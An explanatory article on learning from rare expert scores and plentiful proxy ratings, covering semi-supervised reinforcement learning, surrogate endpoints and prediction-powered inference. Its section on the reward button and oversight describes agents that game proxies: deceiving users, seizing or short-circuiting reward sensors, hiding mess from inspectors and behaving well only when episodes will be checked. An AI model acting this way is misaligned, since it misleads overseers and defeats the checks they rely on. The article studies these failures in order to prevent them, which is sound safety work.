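# Learning values from a rarely observed true reward and plentiful proxy signals

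## The problem of a reward that is rarely seen

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program tries out actions, receives a number called the reward for how well things went, and gradually favors the actions that earn more. A video game can supply this reward constantly because it keeps score, but much of the work that people would like to hand over has no automatic score. A competent person has to examine and judge the results, and has time for only a small share of them. Signals that are easier to get are available for every result, such as a customer's rating, a diagnosis code in a hospital's records, or the grade that one language model gives to another's answer. These signals carry information about the true reward, but they are sometimes wrong, often in a consistent direction.

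Learning from a few trusted scores and many easily obtained proxy scores is partly a statistical problem (how to estimate an average when most of the values are missing) and partly a reinforcement learning problem (how to choose actions based on such estimates). The example of a telephone help line can introduce the terms used in both fields.

### A help line as running example

Think of a help line for people whose internet connection has failed. One call, from greeting to hang-up, is an *episode*. At each moment the operator is in some *state* (what the caller has reported, what the two of them have already tried) and takes an *action*, such as asking for another restart or booking a technician. The operator's *policy* is the rule that picks the action in each state, whether it takes the form of a printed script or a trained neural network. Rewards can come at any step, and the *return*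 is their sum from a given step to the end of the episode. The *value function* of a policy π is the return to expect from a state s:

V_π(s) = E[ r_t + r_{t+1} + … + r_T | s_t = s ]

Here E means the average over all the ways the call could go under π, r_t is the reward at step t, and T is the last step. A companion function, Q_π(s, a), fixes the next action as a and follows π after that. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, defines both functions this way but adds a discount factor, which shrinks later rewards and keeps the sum finite in tasks that never end. Because calls end, the undiscounted sum is enough here. The operator wants to know whether Q is higher for booking a technician or for a third restart when a caller has already restarted the router twice.

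Each call to this help line has one reward, at the end. The *true reward*, or true score, comes from an expert who listens to the recording and checks a week later whether the connection still works. The *proxy signal* is the rating that callers leave as they hang up. Calls that the expert has scored are *labelled episodes*. The rest are unlabelled, and for them the company has only the rating. The company can use the labelled calls to train a *reward model*, which predicts the expert's score from data recorded for every call, such as the rating, the length and the transcript.

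The company has 10,000 calls, all handled under one policy and rated by users. The expert has scored 200 of them, picked at random. Ratings and true scores both have a standard deviation of 10 points, they correlate at 0.6, and the ratings run 2 points too high on average. If the relation between them is a straight line, a call rated 10 points above the average rating has, on average, a true score 6 points above the average true score. Individual calls scatter around that prediction with a standard deviation of 8 points (10 × √(1 − 0.6²)). A rating accounts for 36% (0.6²) of the variance in true scores, so it narrows the uncertainty about a call only a little.

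Suppose the company wants to know the average true score that this policy earns. It could average the expert's 200 scores. Another 200 random calls would give a slightly different answer, and the *variance* measures that scatter. For an average of n independent scores it equals the variance of a single score divided by n, here 10²/200 = 0.5. The repeated answers would centre on the right number, so the *bias*, the gap between the average of the estimate and the truth, is zero. Alternatively the company could average all 10,000 ratings. The variance drops to 10²/10,000 = 0.01, but the answers now centre on a number 2 points too high. *Mean squared error* puts both kinds of error on one scale:

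MSE = bias² + variance

The mean squared error is 0.5 for the 200 true scores, a typical error of about 0.7 points. For the 10,000 ratings it is 2² + 0.01 = 4.01, a typical error of about 2 points. There are fifty times as many ratings as true scores, yet their squared error is about eight times as large. Even a million ratings would hardly reduce this error, because extra ratings reduce only the variance. The company can't detect the 2-point bias without true scores.

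### Labelled episodes, unlabelled episodes and the reward button

In May 2016 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described the problem in an informal essay titled *Semi-supervised reinforcement learning*. The name comes from semi-supervised learning, where a program learns to classify examples of which only a few are labelled with the right answer. In Christiano's version, the learner sees its reward only in labelled episodes. In unlabelled episodes it still acts and observes what happens. The aim is a policy that does well on every episode, including the unlabelled ones. Each episode may have a fixed chance of being labelled, or the learner may request labels for the episodes from which it expects to learn most.

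A learner can always discard the unlabelled episodes and run an ordinary algorithm on the rest. With labels on 2% of episodes, that takes about fifty times as many episodes as full labelling would, so the challenge is to do better. Christiano measured this with a single figure, N + 1000F, where N is the number of episodes, F is the number of labels, and lower is better. The help line's data come to 10,000 + 1000 × 200 = 210,000, and scoring every call would have brought the figure to 10,010,000. An algorithm that needs 100 fewer labels but 50,000 more episodes has a lower total. The weight of 1000 is only a stand-in for the burden of an expert's attention relative to that of one more run. A recent restatement, *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026), fixes the number of labels instead. The data already exist, the learner may have the rewards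 revealed for B states, and the best way to choose those states is the one whose labels lead to the policy with the highest true return.

Christiano was motivated more by safety than by the need to save on evaluations. Suppose a user presses a button whenever an agent has done well. If the press is the reward, the agent's task is to cause presses, and good work is only one way to do that. The agent could also make poor work look good, mislead the user, or take control of the button. An algorithm that learned any of these would be doing exactly what its designers had specified. Christiano proposed using a careful evaluation as the reward instead, though it is too slow for more than a few episodes. The agent observes the button press in every episode, like any other feature of its surroundings, and treats it as evidence about what is good. The press should carry weight as long as it correlates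 with the careful evaluation, and none in circumstances where that link has broken, such as after the agent has pressed the button itself.

This works only if the designer can ensure that the careful evaluation catches the trick that fooled the user, and that the agent can't tell beforehand which episodes will be labelled. An agent that could tell might behave well only in those episodes. The labelled episodes must also include some in which the link is broken, and random labels may well miss them. Suppose operators talk callers into undeserved ratings on one call in 100. The chance that 200 random labels contain no such call is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. At one call in 1,000, it is 82%. A reward model trained on labels that contain no such call would have no evidence for discounting the inflated ratings.

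### Scalable oversight, and rewards missing from whole environments

A month after the essay, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), including Christiano, brought the idea to a wider audience in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They placed it under *scalable oversight*, the question of how to supervise a system when there is too little time to examine everything it does. Their example is a robot that cleans an office. The owner wants something like a high rating from a user who has spent a few hours inspecting the result. The signals available every time are whether the user looks happy on walking in and whether dirt is visible on the floor. A robot that hides the mess under the rug does well on both of these proxies. If the reward comes from occasional inspections, the robot gains nothing by hiding the mess and only makes the user's reaction a worse predictor of the inspection result. Amodei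 and colleagues also conjectured, without experimental evidence, that such an agent might have an incentive to be transparent, because it benefits from accurate proxy feedback on how an inspection would turn out.

They saw two uses for unlabelled episodes. The first is to fill in the missing rewards with a trained predictor, giving estimated rewards less weight than observed ones. The learner might move through a series of proxies, from the detailed evaluation to the question "is the room clean?" and then to a check for dirt, learning when each one holds. The second use, which needs no proxy, is to improve value estimates by learning which states follow which actions. On the help line, a call with neither score nor rating still shows how often a third restart fails to fix the problem.

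*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) proposed starting with simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. The agent would see its reward on a random 10% of episodes, to test whether it learns nearly as fast as when it sees the reward on every episode. Atari games would come next, and there the agent would rely mostly on the score displayed on the screen, which it could tamper with in some versions. The following year, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents on Atari games and simulated robot locomotion without access to the reward function. People compared pairs of short clips of the agent's behaviour, and the method needed this feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions.

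*Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (Finn, Yu and colleagues, 2016) studies a variant in which the reward is known throughout some environments and unknown throughout others. For example, a self-driving car might learn with full rewards on closed courses and then have to improve on highways and city streets where nobody scores its driving. The car can practise on the closed courses as much as needed, so labelled episodes are plentiful, but they come from a narrow range of environments.

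Their method first trains a policy where the reward is known. It then treats that policy's runs as demonstrations and infers from them a reward for the unlabelled environments while continuing to train there. They compared it with stopping after the labelled environments, and with fitting an ordinary reward model to the labels and training on its predictions. Training on the reward model was sometimes worse than stopping. A simulated robot steered around an obstacle 65% of the time with no further training, 29% with the reward model and 79% with their method. In the same three conditions, a simulated arm reached its target 75%, 60% and 98% of the time. On a jumping task the reward model did help, raising success from 56% to 73%, compared with 79% for their method. A likely reason for the failures is that the labelled cases were unrepresentative. In the formal problem, both kinds of environment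 come from the same distribution, but in the experiment the obstacle was 0.2 units high where rewards were known and 0.5 where they were not. The help line's 200 calls are chosen at random, so they resemble the other 9,800 more closely than closed courses resemble highways. A formula that relies on random labels therefore needs further assumptions to apply to Finn's setting.

### Where the problem arises now

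Finn's method also makes no use of proxies, as Sonabend-W, Laha and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Semi-Supervised Off Policy Reinforcement Learning*. They wanted to learn from health records which treatment to give a patient at each stage of an illness. The reward is the patient's outcome, which is often recorded in free-text clinical notes that somebody has to read. Proxies such as diagnosis codes and mentions of medical terms are available for every patient, but they are often too inaccurate to replace the outcome.

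Zhou, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Semi-supervised Method for Risk Prediction with Doubly Censored EHR Data*, studied the onset of type 2 diabetes in 115,236 patients. Reviewers read the charts of a random 1,613 (1.4%), and for everyone else the only indication of onset was the first diabetes code on file. By the last recorded visit, about 17% of the full cohort had such a code, while chart review found diabetes in about 13% of the sample. That gap is too large to be due to chance, and it corresponds to the 2 points on the help line. *A chart review process aided by natural language processing* (2025) reports a median review time of 7 minutes per chart, with software highlighting the relevant passages and an average of 46 notes per patient. Those reviewers were looking for self-harm rather than diabetes, but at their pace the sample of 1,613 would take about 190 hours and the whole cohort about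 13,400.

The same difficulty arises with language models whenever their output is long and no program can check it. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked professionals to compare models' work with human work on tasks that take an expert seven hours on average. Each comparison took over an hour to grade, and the team planned nine comparisons per task for each model. With 220 tasks, that comes to nearly 2,000 comparisons per model. The team also trained an automated grader, which agreed with the experts 66% of the time. The experts agreed with one another 71% of the time, so even the "true" score is noisy in such a setting.

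Training needs far more scores than testing does. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained models to write short stories and research plans, using a stronger language model in place of the human expert. Training directly on the stronger model's scores took up to roughly 100,000 of them, far too many to collect from human experts who need an hour for each score.

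A team with 10,000 rated calls and 200 expert-scored ones needs to take several steps in order. It first uses the 200 to check what the ratings measure and where they go wrong. It then uses them to correct the average of the 10,000, and works out how many labels the ratings save and whether some remaining bias is worth accepting for lower variance. Next, it estimates values for separate states and actions, each of which has few of the 200 labels. It then decides which calls the expert should score next and trains the policy on a mixture of true and estimated rewards. During training, the team needs to watch for ratings that keep rising while true scores fall. It also needs to keep collecting true scores, because a changed policy produces calls unlike those on which the ratings were checked.

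## Checking what a cheap signal measures

The 200 calls that have both a rating and an expert's score are the company's only evidence about what the ratings measure. Before relying on the other 9,800 ratings, the company should use those 200 calls to estimate the average gap and the correlation between rating and true score. It should then check whether either figure changes with the kind of call or the operator's policy.

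### What 200 doubly scored calls can show

To measure the gap, the company subtracts the true score from the rating on each of the 200 calls and averages the differences. With standard deviations of 10 and a correlation of 0.6, the differences have a standard deviation of √(10² + 10² − 2 × 0.6 × 10 × 10) ≈ 8.9 points. Their average has a standard error (its typical sampling error) of 8.9/√200 ≈ 0.63. If the average difference is 2 points, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.8 to 3.2. The interval for a measured correlation of 0.6 runs from about 0.50 to 0.68. The company can therefore be fairly sure that the ratings run too high and that they carry some information about the true score, but it can't tell whether the excess is one point or three.

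Differences between kinds of call are harder to detect. Suppose 40 of the 200 calls ended with a technician's visit and 160 did not. The standard error of the difference between the two groups' gaps is √(80/40 + 80/160) ≈ 1.6 points, where 80 is the variance of the difference on a single call. The gaps would have to differ by about 3 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. The company should also choose a few groupings in advance, because about one in twenty arbitrary groupings would show an apparent difference by luck.

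A more serious limit is that all 200 calls come from one policy. If the company tries a new script in which the operator apologizes more, the average true score might fall from 70 to 69 while the average rating rises from 72 to 74. The correlation within each script may still be 0.6, yet the company would choose the worse script if it relied on ratings. It can discover this only by collecting true scores from calls under the new script. With 100 labelled calls under each script, it would detect the 3-point increase in the gap between rating and true score about two times in three.

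### Why correlation is not enough

Medical researchers face the same problem when they replace a slow outcome, such as survival, with a quicker one, which they call a surrogate endpoint. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a definition that is still the usual starting point. As *Informed decision‐making*, a review of methods for evaluating surrogates, explains, testing whether a treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid way to test whether it affects the true outcome. For this to hold, the surrogate has to capture all of the true outcome's dependence on the treatment. On the help line the treatment is the choice of script, and the condition becomes:

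E[ true score | rating, script ] = E[ true score | rating ]

In other words, once the company knows a call's rating, learning which script the operator used should not change its prediction of the true score. The apologetic script violates this condition, because a call rated 74 has an expected true score of 70 + 0.6 × 2 = 71.2 under the old script and 69 under the new one. If the condition had held, with the same slope of 0.6, a 2-point rise in ratings would have meant a 1.2-point rise in true scores.

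*Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint*, a study of multiple sclerosis patients, lists four conditions that researchers usually check. The treatment must affect the true outcome, it must affect the surrogate, the two must correlate, and the treatment's effect on the true outcome must no longer be statistically significant after adjustment for the surrogate. Correlation is only one of these conditions, and the ratings meet it under both scripts.

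A small sample can pass the last item simply because it is too small to reliably reveal a discrepancy. With 100 labelled calls per script, the standard error of the adjusted difference is about 8 × √(2/100) ≈ 1.1 points, so the company would miss the 2.2-point discrepancy about half the time. According to *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints*, this lack of statistical power is a main reason why researchers found the criterion hard to verify in a single trial. They turned to pooling several trials. A company that has changed its script several times could likewise compare the changes in average rating with the changes in average true score. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls full capture a "very high, and probably unrealistic standard". It is more useful as a description of what could go wrong than as a test that a company should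 expect its ratings to pass.

### People choose what they rate

Ratings can mislead even when each one is sincere. Suppose callers choose between two equally good chat assistants, A and B. Half of the callers are easy-going and rate either assistant 80, and the other half are demanding and rate either 60. If four in five easy-going callers pick A and four in five demanding callers pick B, A's average rating is 76 and B's is 64. Statisticians call this confounding, because the callers' temperament affects both which assistant they choose and how they rate it.

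In *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, Jin and Syrgkanis (2026) worked out what a company can learn about language models from such data. Their design combines three sources: a large log of which model each user chose and how the result scored, a small experiment that assigns models at random, and a simulator that reruns any model on stored requests. The simulator is possible because a language model can answer the same request again.

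The experiment supplies a scoring rule r\*(x, m), the average score that its users give to output m in context x. The simulator supplies the outputs that model a would produce in that context. Jin and Syrgkanis proved that averaging the rule over those outputs gives the score the model would earn if the company assigned it to everyone:

q(x, a) = E[ r\*(x, M) ], with M drawn from the simulator for context x and model a

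The theorem needs five assumptions:

- Chance alone assigns models in the experiment.
- The simulator reproduces the real distribution of outputs and stays within the range that the experiment covers.
- The log and the experiment measure the same outcome, and the same user would judge the same output alike in both.
- Hidden traits of the user do not affect the output once the context and the model are fixed.
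- The experiment's contexts come from the population of interest. (Only the overall average for each model needs this one.)

Because assignment is random and nothing hidden influences the output, the people who see a given output in the experiment are a typical mix of users, so their average score is the right one to attach to it. In the log, the people who see an output have mostly chosen the model that wrote it, so their average score reflects their tastes as well as the output's quality. A larger log makes that average more precise but doesn't separate the two influences. The log can still reduce the variance of the estimate once the experiment has determined which quantity to estimate, for example by providing a first guess that is corrected using the experimental scores.

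The experiment could compare its models without a simulator by averaging the scores each one received. With the simulator, a score given to one model's output also helps to evaluate other models that write similar things. This part of the design would not work on the help line, where a hidden trait such as a caller's impatience affects the output by changing what the operator says next. Jin and Syrgkanis restrict their result to single-round generation for this reason. The company can still assign callers to scripts at random and compare the expert's scores.

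Jin and Syrgkanis then compared six estimators that use the log to different degrees. For summarization, they used summaries of 48 difficult news articles by 20 models, one per article from each model, all graded by a language model. They built logs and experiments by resampling these summaries for four types of user with different priorities. Each estimator recommended a model for held-out articles, and its regret was how much lower that model scored than the best one. In the table, a lower rank is better, and extra regret is the percentage by which a method's regret exceeded the best method's in each setting, averaged over 48 settings.

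| Estimator | How it uses the data | Average rank | Extra regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVCI | Pools log and experiment, with a weight chosen by testing on experimental data | 2.04 | 4.8% |
| OBS-Only | Uses the log alone | 2.83 | 7.9% |
| EXP-Only | Uses the experiment alone | 2.90 | 8.8% |
| Grounded | Predicts from the log, then corrects with the experiment | 3.21 | 7.9% |
| CVCI-Residual | Predicts from the log, then fits the remaining error on pooled data | 4.40 | 24.0% |
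| Representation-EXP | Learns features from the log, then fits scores to them with the experiment | 5.62 | 77.6% |

The log alone came second, so confounding did little harm to the recommendations in this test, though nobody could have known that from the log. The size of the experiment mattered more than the size of the log. With 2,000 logged outcomes and 20 experimental ones, EXP-Only had a regret of 0.0170 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.0128 for the best method that used the log. With 200 experimental outcomes, EXP-Only was slightly ahead, at 0.0121. A log ten times larger reduced the best log-based method's regret only to 0.0120. Differences this small may be noise, because EXP-Only's regret with 20 experimental outcomes was 0.0170 in one comparison and 0.0140 in the other, even though it does not use the log.

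The ranking of the estimators also depends on the task. Jin and Syrgkanis tested how well four of them recovered each model's average score. Representation-EXP, the worst at recommending a model, had the smallest typical error on this task, 0.020, compared with 0.048 for OBS-Only and 0.084 for EXP-Only.

The coding test shows why Representation-EXP helps in some cases and not others. Each program patch received a score that combined whether it fixed the fault with its size, its locality and its focus on the issue. When fixing the fault had a weight of 0, Representation-EXP had a regret 0.0039 lower than the better of OBS-Only and CVCI. This advantage disappeared at a weight of about 0.25, and at a weight of 1 its regret was 0.0415 higher. The features learned from the log described the patches' appearance, and they explained 35% of the variation in the target at a weight of 0 but 8% at a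 weight of 1. A company can run the same check by measuring how well features from its proxy data predict the true score on held-out labelled episodes. Both tests used artificial logs and experiments, so they are better evidence about when each method helps than about which one to adopt.

### Ratings that already count the future

Adding up ratings may give the wrong total even when each rating is accurate. Suppose the company asks for a rating after every exchange, and callers answer according to how they expect things to turn out. Once the operator has found the fault, a technician can certainly fix it, and a fixed connection is worth 70 points, so the value at that moment is 70 and the caller gives a rating of 70. The operator books the technician, the call ends well, and the caller gives 70 again. The ratings add up to 140, although the only true reward was the 70 at the end.

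Now suppose the operator asks five needless questions before booking. The caller still expects a fix after each one, so they give another 70 each time. The total reaches 7 × 70 = 490, but the caller gets the same single benefit. A learner that treated each rating as a reward and maximized the sum would delay the booking for as long as it could.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) found that mixing even a little value into reward can produce the worst possible behaviour. Van Roy's Stanford lecture notes, *Reward Learning* (2025), teach the result with the same three-state example. An agent starts in a common state with a reward of 0. Each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability ε and takes the agent to an intermediate state, where the reward is −1 per step. There it can stay or move on to the goal, which gives a reward of M once and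 returns it to the common state.

With M = 100 and ε = 1/100, an agent that always moves on earns an average of 0.01 × (100 − 1)/1.02 ≈ 0.97 points per step. Suppose the proxy matches the true reward except in the intermediate state, where it gives M/20 = 5 points because that state leads to the goal. Always moving on earns 0.01 × (100 + 5)/1.02 ≈ 1.03 proxy points per step, while staying in the intermediate state earns 5. An agent maximizing the proxy therefore stays there and earns a true reward of −1 per step, the lowest available. For any positive M, the agent stays whenever ε is below 1/19.

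In the general result, the proxy is a blend, (1 − β) × reward + β × value, apart from shifts and changes of scale. For any fixed β, however small, the agent ends up at −1 if M is large enough and ε is small enough. Marklund and colleagues proved this only for the three-state example, but they expect similar trouble wherever an agent can rarely revisit high-reward states and can linger in states with high value but low reward.

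Reward models can acquire this fault from human judgments. The method Christiano, Leike and colleagues used to learn from comparisons of clips assumes that people prefer the clip with more reward, but people also consider where each clip is heading. Marklund and colleagues showed that if people compare single steps from the same state and take the future fully into account, the standard method learns the value function, up to a constant, instead of the reward. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, for example, the player has to use a ladder to reach a key, and an agent trained on a learned reward stayed on the top rung. Van Roy describes a remedy that scores each clip by its rewards plus the value of its final state, and learns both the reward and value functions from the same choices.

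People may instead judge how good each decision was. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, studied this possibility. The advantage of an action is the value of taking it minus the value of the best action available:

A\*(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s)

The best action scores 0 and every worse action scores below 0. If the learner treats these scores as rewards, it still finds the right policy, because delaying can never produce a positive total. On the help line, a harmless extra question would score 0, and one that wasted the caller's time would score below 0.

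That protection depends on the zeros being exact. Suppose a learned estimate gives +0.5 to an extra question that doesn't advance the call. The operator can repeat the question indefinitely and gain half a point each time. Knox and colleagues found that such errors matter when the best action in some state has an estimated advantage other than 0, and that the damage depends on how much the agent can collect by repeating a loop. They prefer to pick the action with the highest estimated advantage at each step, without summing the estimates across steps.

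How a learner can use a signal therefore depends on whether it measures reward, value or advantage. Collecting a single rating at the end of each call avoids double counting. If the company collects ratings after each exchange, it can plot their sum against call length for the labelled episodes. A sum that grows with length while the true score stays flat suggests that callers are rating how well they expect the call to turn out.

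### Signals the learner can corrupt

An operator can also change the rating directly, for example by telling callers that a low rating will cancel their technician. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) asked what an agent can learn when the reward it observes may differ from the true reward in some states. In one of their examples, a house robot short-circuits its reward sensor by standing in the shower, so it observes the maximum reward there.

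They first proved that nothing can be guaranteed without an assumption about the corruption. Suppose the robot has 100 steps to divide between the shower, where it observes a reward of 1, and the kitchen, where it observes 0. These observations could both be correct, or they could both be corrupt, with true rewards of 0 in the shower and 1 in the kitchen. The robot observes the same rewards in either case, so it behaves the same way, and its true rewards across the two cases add up to 100. In at least one case, it must therefore earn 50 or less when it could have earned 100.

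The theorem extends this argument to any set of states. If every true reward function and every form of corruption is possible, then every policy's worst-case loss is at least half that of the worst policy. Exploring longer does not help, because every observation is also consistent with the true rewards being reversed.

Everitt and colleagues then made the problem much easier. They let designers guarantee that some states are free of corruption, limited the number of corrupt states elsewhere, removed traps, and made states with high true reward common. They compared an agent that maximizes observed reward with one that treats the observations only as evidence about the true reward. Both can still have a long-run loss of 0.99 per step, out of a possible 1, when there are 100 states outside the guaranteed set and only two of them are corrupt. Christiano's agent, which treats a button press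 as evidence, could fail in the same way without its careful evaluations.

The agent learns a state's reward only while it is in that state, so it can't check a corrupt state's reward from anywhere else. With what Everitt and colleagues call decoupled feedback, the agent can also observe a state's reward from other states. Suppose there are two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and at most one of them is corrupt. If the agent observes both rewards from each state, and both times sees 0 for the first and 1 for the second, these must be the true rewards, because at least one of the states is not corrupt. An agent that observes each reward only in its own state, and sees the same 0 and 1, can rule out only one of the four possible combinations of true rewards.

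In general, the agent can learn all the true rewards if it can travel between all the states and observe each state's reward either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q states, where q is the largest number of states that may be corrupt. With q = 1, the agent can take the majority of three reports. Everitt and colleagues count one version of semi-supervised reinforcement learning as decoupled, since a supervisor can evaluate a situation from outside it. The help line's expert does this by checking the call and the connection afterwards, when the operator can no longer pressure anyone.

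The majority vote relies on corruption arising where the report is made, which is plausible for a faulty sensor but less so for a mistaken judge. A confident but wrong explanation that convinces the caller may also convince three experts who read the transcript, and their agreement would then be no evidence that the explanation is correct. Everitt and colleagues accept that errors in human evaluation probably need different assumptions. The later check on the connection is valuable because it doesn't depend on what anyone said during the call.

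### When nobody has the true score

Sometimes a researcher has several imperfect graders but no expert to ask. Egami and Shin (2026), in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, show what can be recovered from three or more such graders. In a simplified case, three graders mark each call as solved or unsolved, half of the calls are truly solved, and each grader is equally likely to err in either direction. Graders 1 and 2 agree on 74% of calls, 1 and 3 on 70%, and 2 and 3 on 65%. If their mistakes are independent, accuracies of 90%, 80% and 75% for graders 1, 2 and 3 would produce these agreement rates.

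Accuracies of 10%, 20% and 25% would produce the same agreement rates, so the researcher must also assume that at least one grader is right more often than wrong. The assumption that graders make mistakes independently is more demanding. If graders 1 and 2 shared enough mistakes to agree on 84% of calls, the same calculation would put grader 1's accuracy at about 98% when it was still 90%. Egami and Shin weaken this assumption by letting mistakes depend on recorded features of each item, such as the length or difficulty of a text. Graders may then share any source of error that those features capture. With three yes-or-no graders, there is no general way to test the assumption from the data. A fourth grader allows a partial test, because the pattern of agreement then has to satisfy six further constraints.

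In a simulation based on 12,973 political advertisements, the 95% confidence intervals from a majority vote of three graders contained the right answer less than 2% of the time. The intervals from Egami and Shin's method contained it 94.8% of the time, but the simulated errors were independent by design. Egami and Shin also tried the method on 1,412 real complaints about Chinese officials, using labels from three language models, two of them from the same family. There its intervals contained the expert-based benchmark 86% of the time, compared with 98% for a method that used 500 expert labels. When independence is in serious doubt, they recommend collecting at least a few expert labels. If researchers control which items the experts label, they can correct the proxy labels without assuming anything about those labels' errors.

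The essay *value learning in the absence of ground truth* takes the more radical view that human values may have no fixed true score, because the right value to act on changes with time and circumstance. For example, leaving a party early is usually fine, but perhaps not when it is your sister's bachelorette party. People manage to behave well without a complete system of ethics, which the essay takes as a reason to think a machine could learn to do so too.

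Louis Narens and Brian Skyrms start from the problem that two people's satisfactions have no common scale. In their model, each person estimates the ratio between what is at stake for one and for the other, and the two adjust their ratios until they match. The outcome is a convention that depends on the initial estimates, and it can be bad for everyone else. The essay's example is two people who agree to rob a bank.

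Richard Pettigrew proposes averaging the preferences of a person's past, present and future selves. Suppose that saving 15% of income for retirement is worth 10 to the future self, 6 to the present self and 3 to the past self, while saving 10% is worth 4, 9 and 7 respectively. Equal weights favour saving 10%, by 6.7 to 6.3. Giving the future self half of the weight, and splitting the rest equally, favours saving 15%, by 7.25 to 6. The choice depends on the weights, and Pettigrew offers considerations for setting them but no firm rule. The method also doesn't exclude a future self with terrible values.

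In Abram Demski's proposal, people first rank the possible actions in a task by how desirable they are. AI systems then repeatedly judge and select one another until further rounds change nothing, though the process can be reopened later. If the first rankings are poor, later rounds may not correct them, because every judge descends from the systems that people selected at the start. The essay considers this proposal the most promising of the three, though hard to implement, and reports no experiments with any of them.

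## Correcting cheap scores with a few true ones

The help line has an expert whose scores the company trusts. The simplest use of those scores is to estimate the average true score that the current policy earns. An estimate that uses the 200 true scores to correct the 10,000 ratings is more accurate than an estimate from either set alone.

### The corrected estimate

Suppose the expert's 200 scores average 70.9. Callers gave those same 200 calls an average rating of 73.0, but the other 9,800 calls have an average rating of only 72.0. By luck, the expert received calls that pleased callers a little more than usual, so their true scores are probably a little high as well. The company can subtract part of the excess:

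corrected estimate = Ȳ_n + λ (F̄_N − F̄_n)

Ȳ_n is the average true score on the n = 200 labelled calls, F̄_n is the average rating on those calls, and F̄_N is the average rating on the N = 9,800 unlabelled ones. The weight λ sets how much the ratings affect the estimate, and at λ = 0 the company ignores them. At λ = 1 the estimate equals the unlabelled calls' average rating plus the labelled calls' average residual (true score minus rating), which gives 72.0 − 2.1 = 69.9.

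For any fixed λ, the estimate is unbiased. Chance alone decided which calls the expert scored, so both rating averages have the same expected value, and their difference is zero on average:

E[corrected estimate] = E[Y] + λ (E[F] − E[F]) = E[Y]

The 2-point excess is in both averages and cancels. The ratings could be 20 points too high, or have nothing to do with the true score, and the estimate would still centre on the right number. What a poor proxy affects is the variance. If σ_Y and σ_F are the standard deviations of true scores and ratings, and ρ is their correlation, then

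Var = (σ_Y² − 2λρσ_Yσ_F + λ²σ_F²)/n + λ²σ_F²/N

The first part comes from the labelled calls, where a true score and a rating tend to be high or low together and so partly offset each other. The second part comes from the unlabelled ratings. As a function of λ this is a parabola, and setting its slope to zero gives the best weight:

λ\* = ρ (σ_Y/σ_F) × N/(N + n)

Putting λ\* back into the variance gives

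Var = σ_Y² [ (1 − ρ²)/n + ρ²/(N + n) ]

The ratings explain a share ρ² of the variance in true scores. The company in effect averages that share over all 10,000 calls, but it can average the remaining share over only 200. For the help line, λ\* is 0.6 × 0.98 = 0.588, so the estimate is 70.9 − 0.588 × 1.0 ≈ 70.3. The last column of the table shows how many true scores would give the same accuracy without the ratings.

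| Estimate | Bias | Variance | Typical error | Worth in true scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 true scores | 0 | 0.500 | 0.71 | 200 |
| 10,000 ratings | 2 | 0.010 | 2.00 | 25 |
| Corrected, λ = 1 | 0 | 0.410 | 0.64 | 244 |
| Corrected, λ = 0.588 | 0 | 0.324 | 0.57 | 309 |
| Corrected, if the correlation were 0.9 (λ = 0.882) | 0 | 0.103 | 0.32 | 970 |

A 95% confidence interval needs only the sample variances s² of two quantities:

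corrected estimate ± 1.96 × √( s²(Y − λF)/n + λ² s²(F)/N )

For the help line this is 70.3 ± 1.1, compared with 70.9 ± 1.4 from the labels alone.

The weight matters more when the correlation is low. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) gives the condition for the version with λ = 1 to beat the labels alone. When labels are a small fraction of the data, the proxy's variance must be less than twice its covariance with the true score. If the two signals have equal standard deviations, that means a correlation above about 0.5. Had the ratings correlated with the true scores at 0.4, using them at full weight would have raised the variance of the company's estimate from 0.50 to 0.61.

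The proxy doesn't need to be on the same scale as the true score, as Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) point out in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* If callers gave stars with a standard deviation of one star, the best λ would be about 5.9 points per star, and the corrected estimate would be exactly as accurate as before. Some software restricts λ to the range from 0 to 1. This makes certain regression problems easier to solve, but it is unnecessary for estimating an average and would waste most of the information in the stars. Even a proxy that falls when the true score rises is useful, because λ is then negative.

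The formula also predicts reasonably well what happens with real data. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (Merad, Martinon and Raki, 2026) estimates how often an AI assistant behaved unsafely in 568 recorded conversations. Experts had found a risk in 52.5% of them, while a language model used as a judge flagged about 65.5%. The judge's ratings correlated with the experts' at about 0.59, nearly the same as on the help line. Merad and colleagues repeatedly hid all but 100 of the expert labels and tried three ways of choosing and correcting them. The 100 labels were worth between 143 and 157, and the formula gives about 140 for labels chosen at random. Intervals based on the judge alone were narrower but rarely contained the right answer.

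### From survey sampling to prediction-powered inference

Survey statisticians have used this estimate for half a century. A census might record everyone's age and address, while an interviewer can ask only a few people about their income. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) shows that the version with λ = 1 is the difference estimator published by Cassel and colleagues in 1976. With a tuned λ, it is the generalized regression estimator, another standard survey method. In the 1990s, missing-data researchers treated unlabelled outcomes as missing and reached a broader version that also handles unequal label probabilities.

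*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) gave the approach its current name. It proposed using predictions from any machine-learning model, with no assumptions about how the model works, and extended the approach from averages to quantities such as quantiles and regression coefficients. It fixed λ at 1. Later that year, *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) added the tuned weight and faster algorithms.

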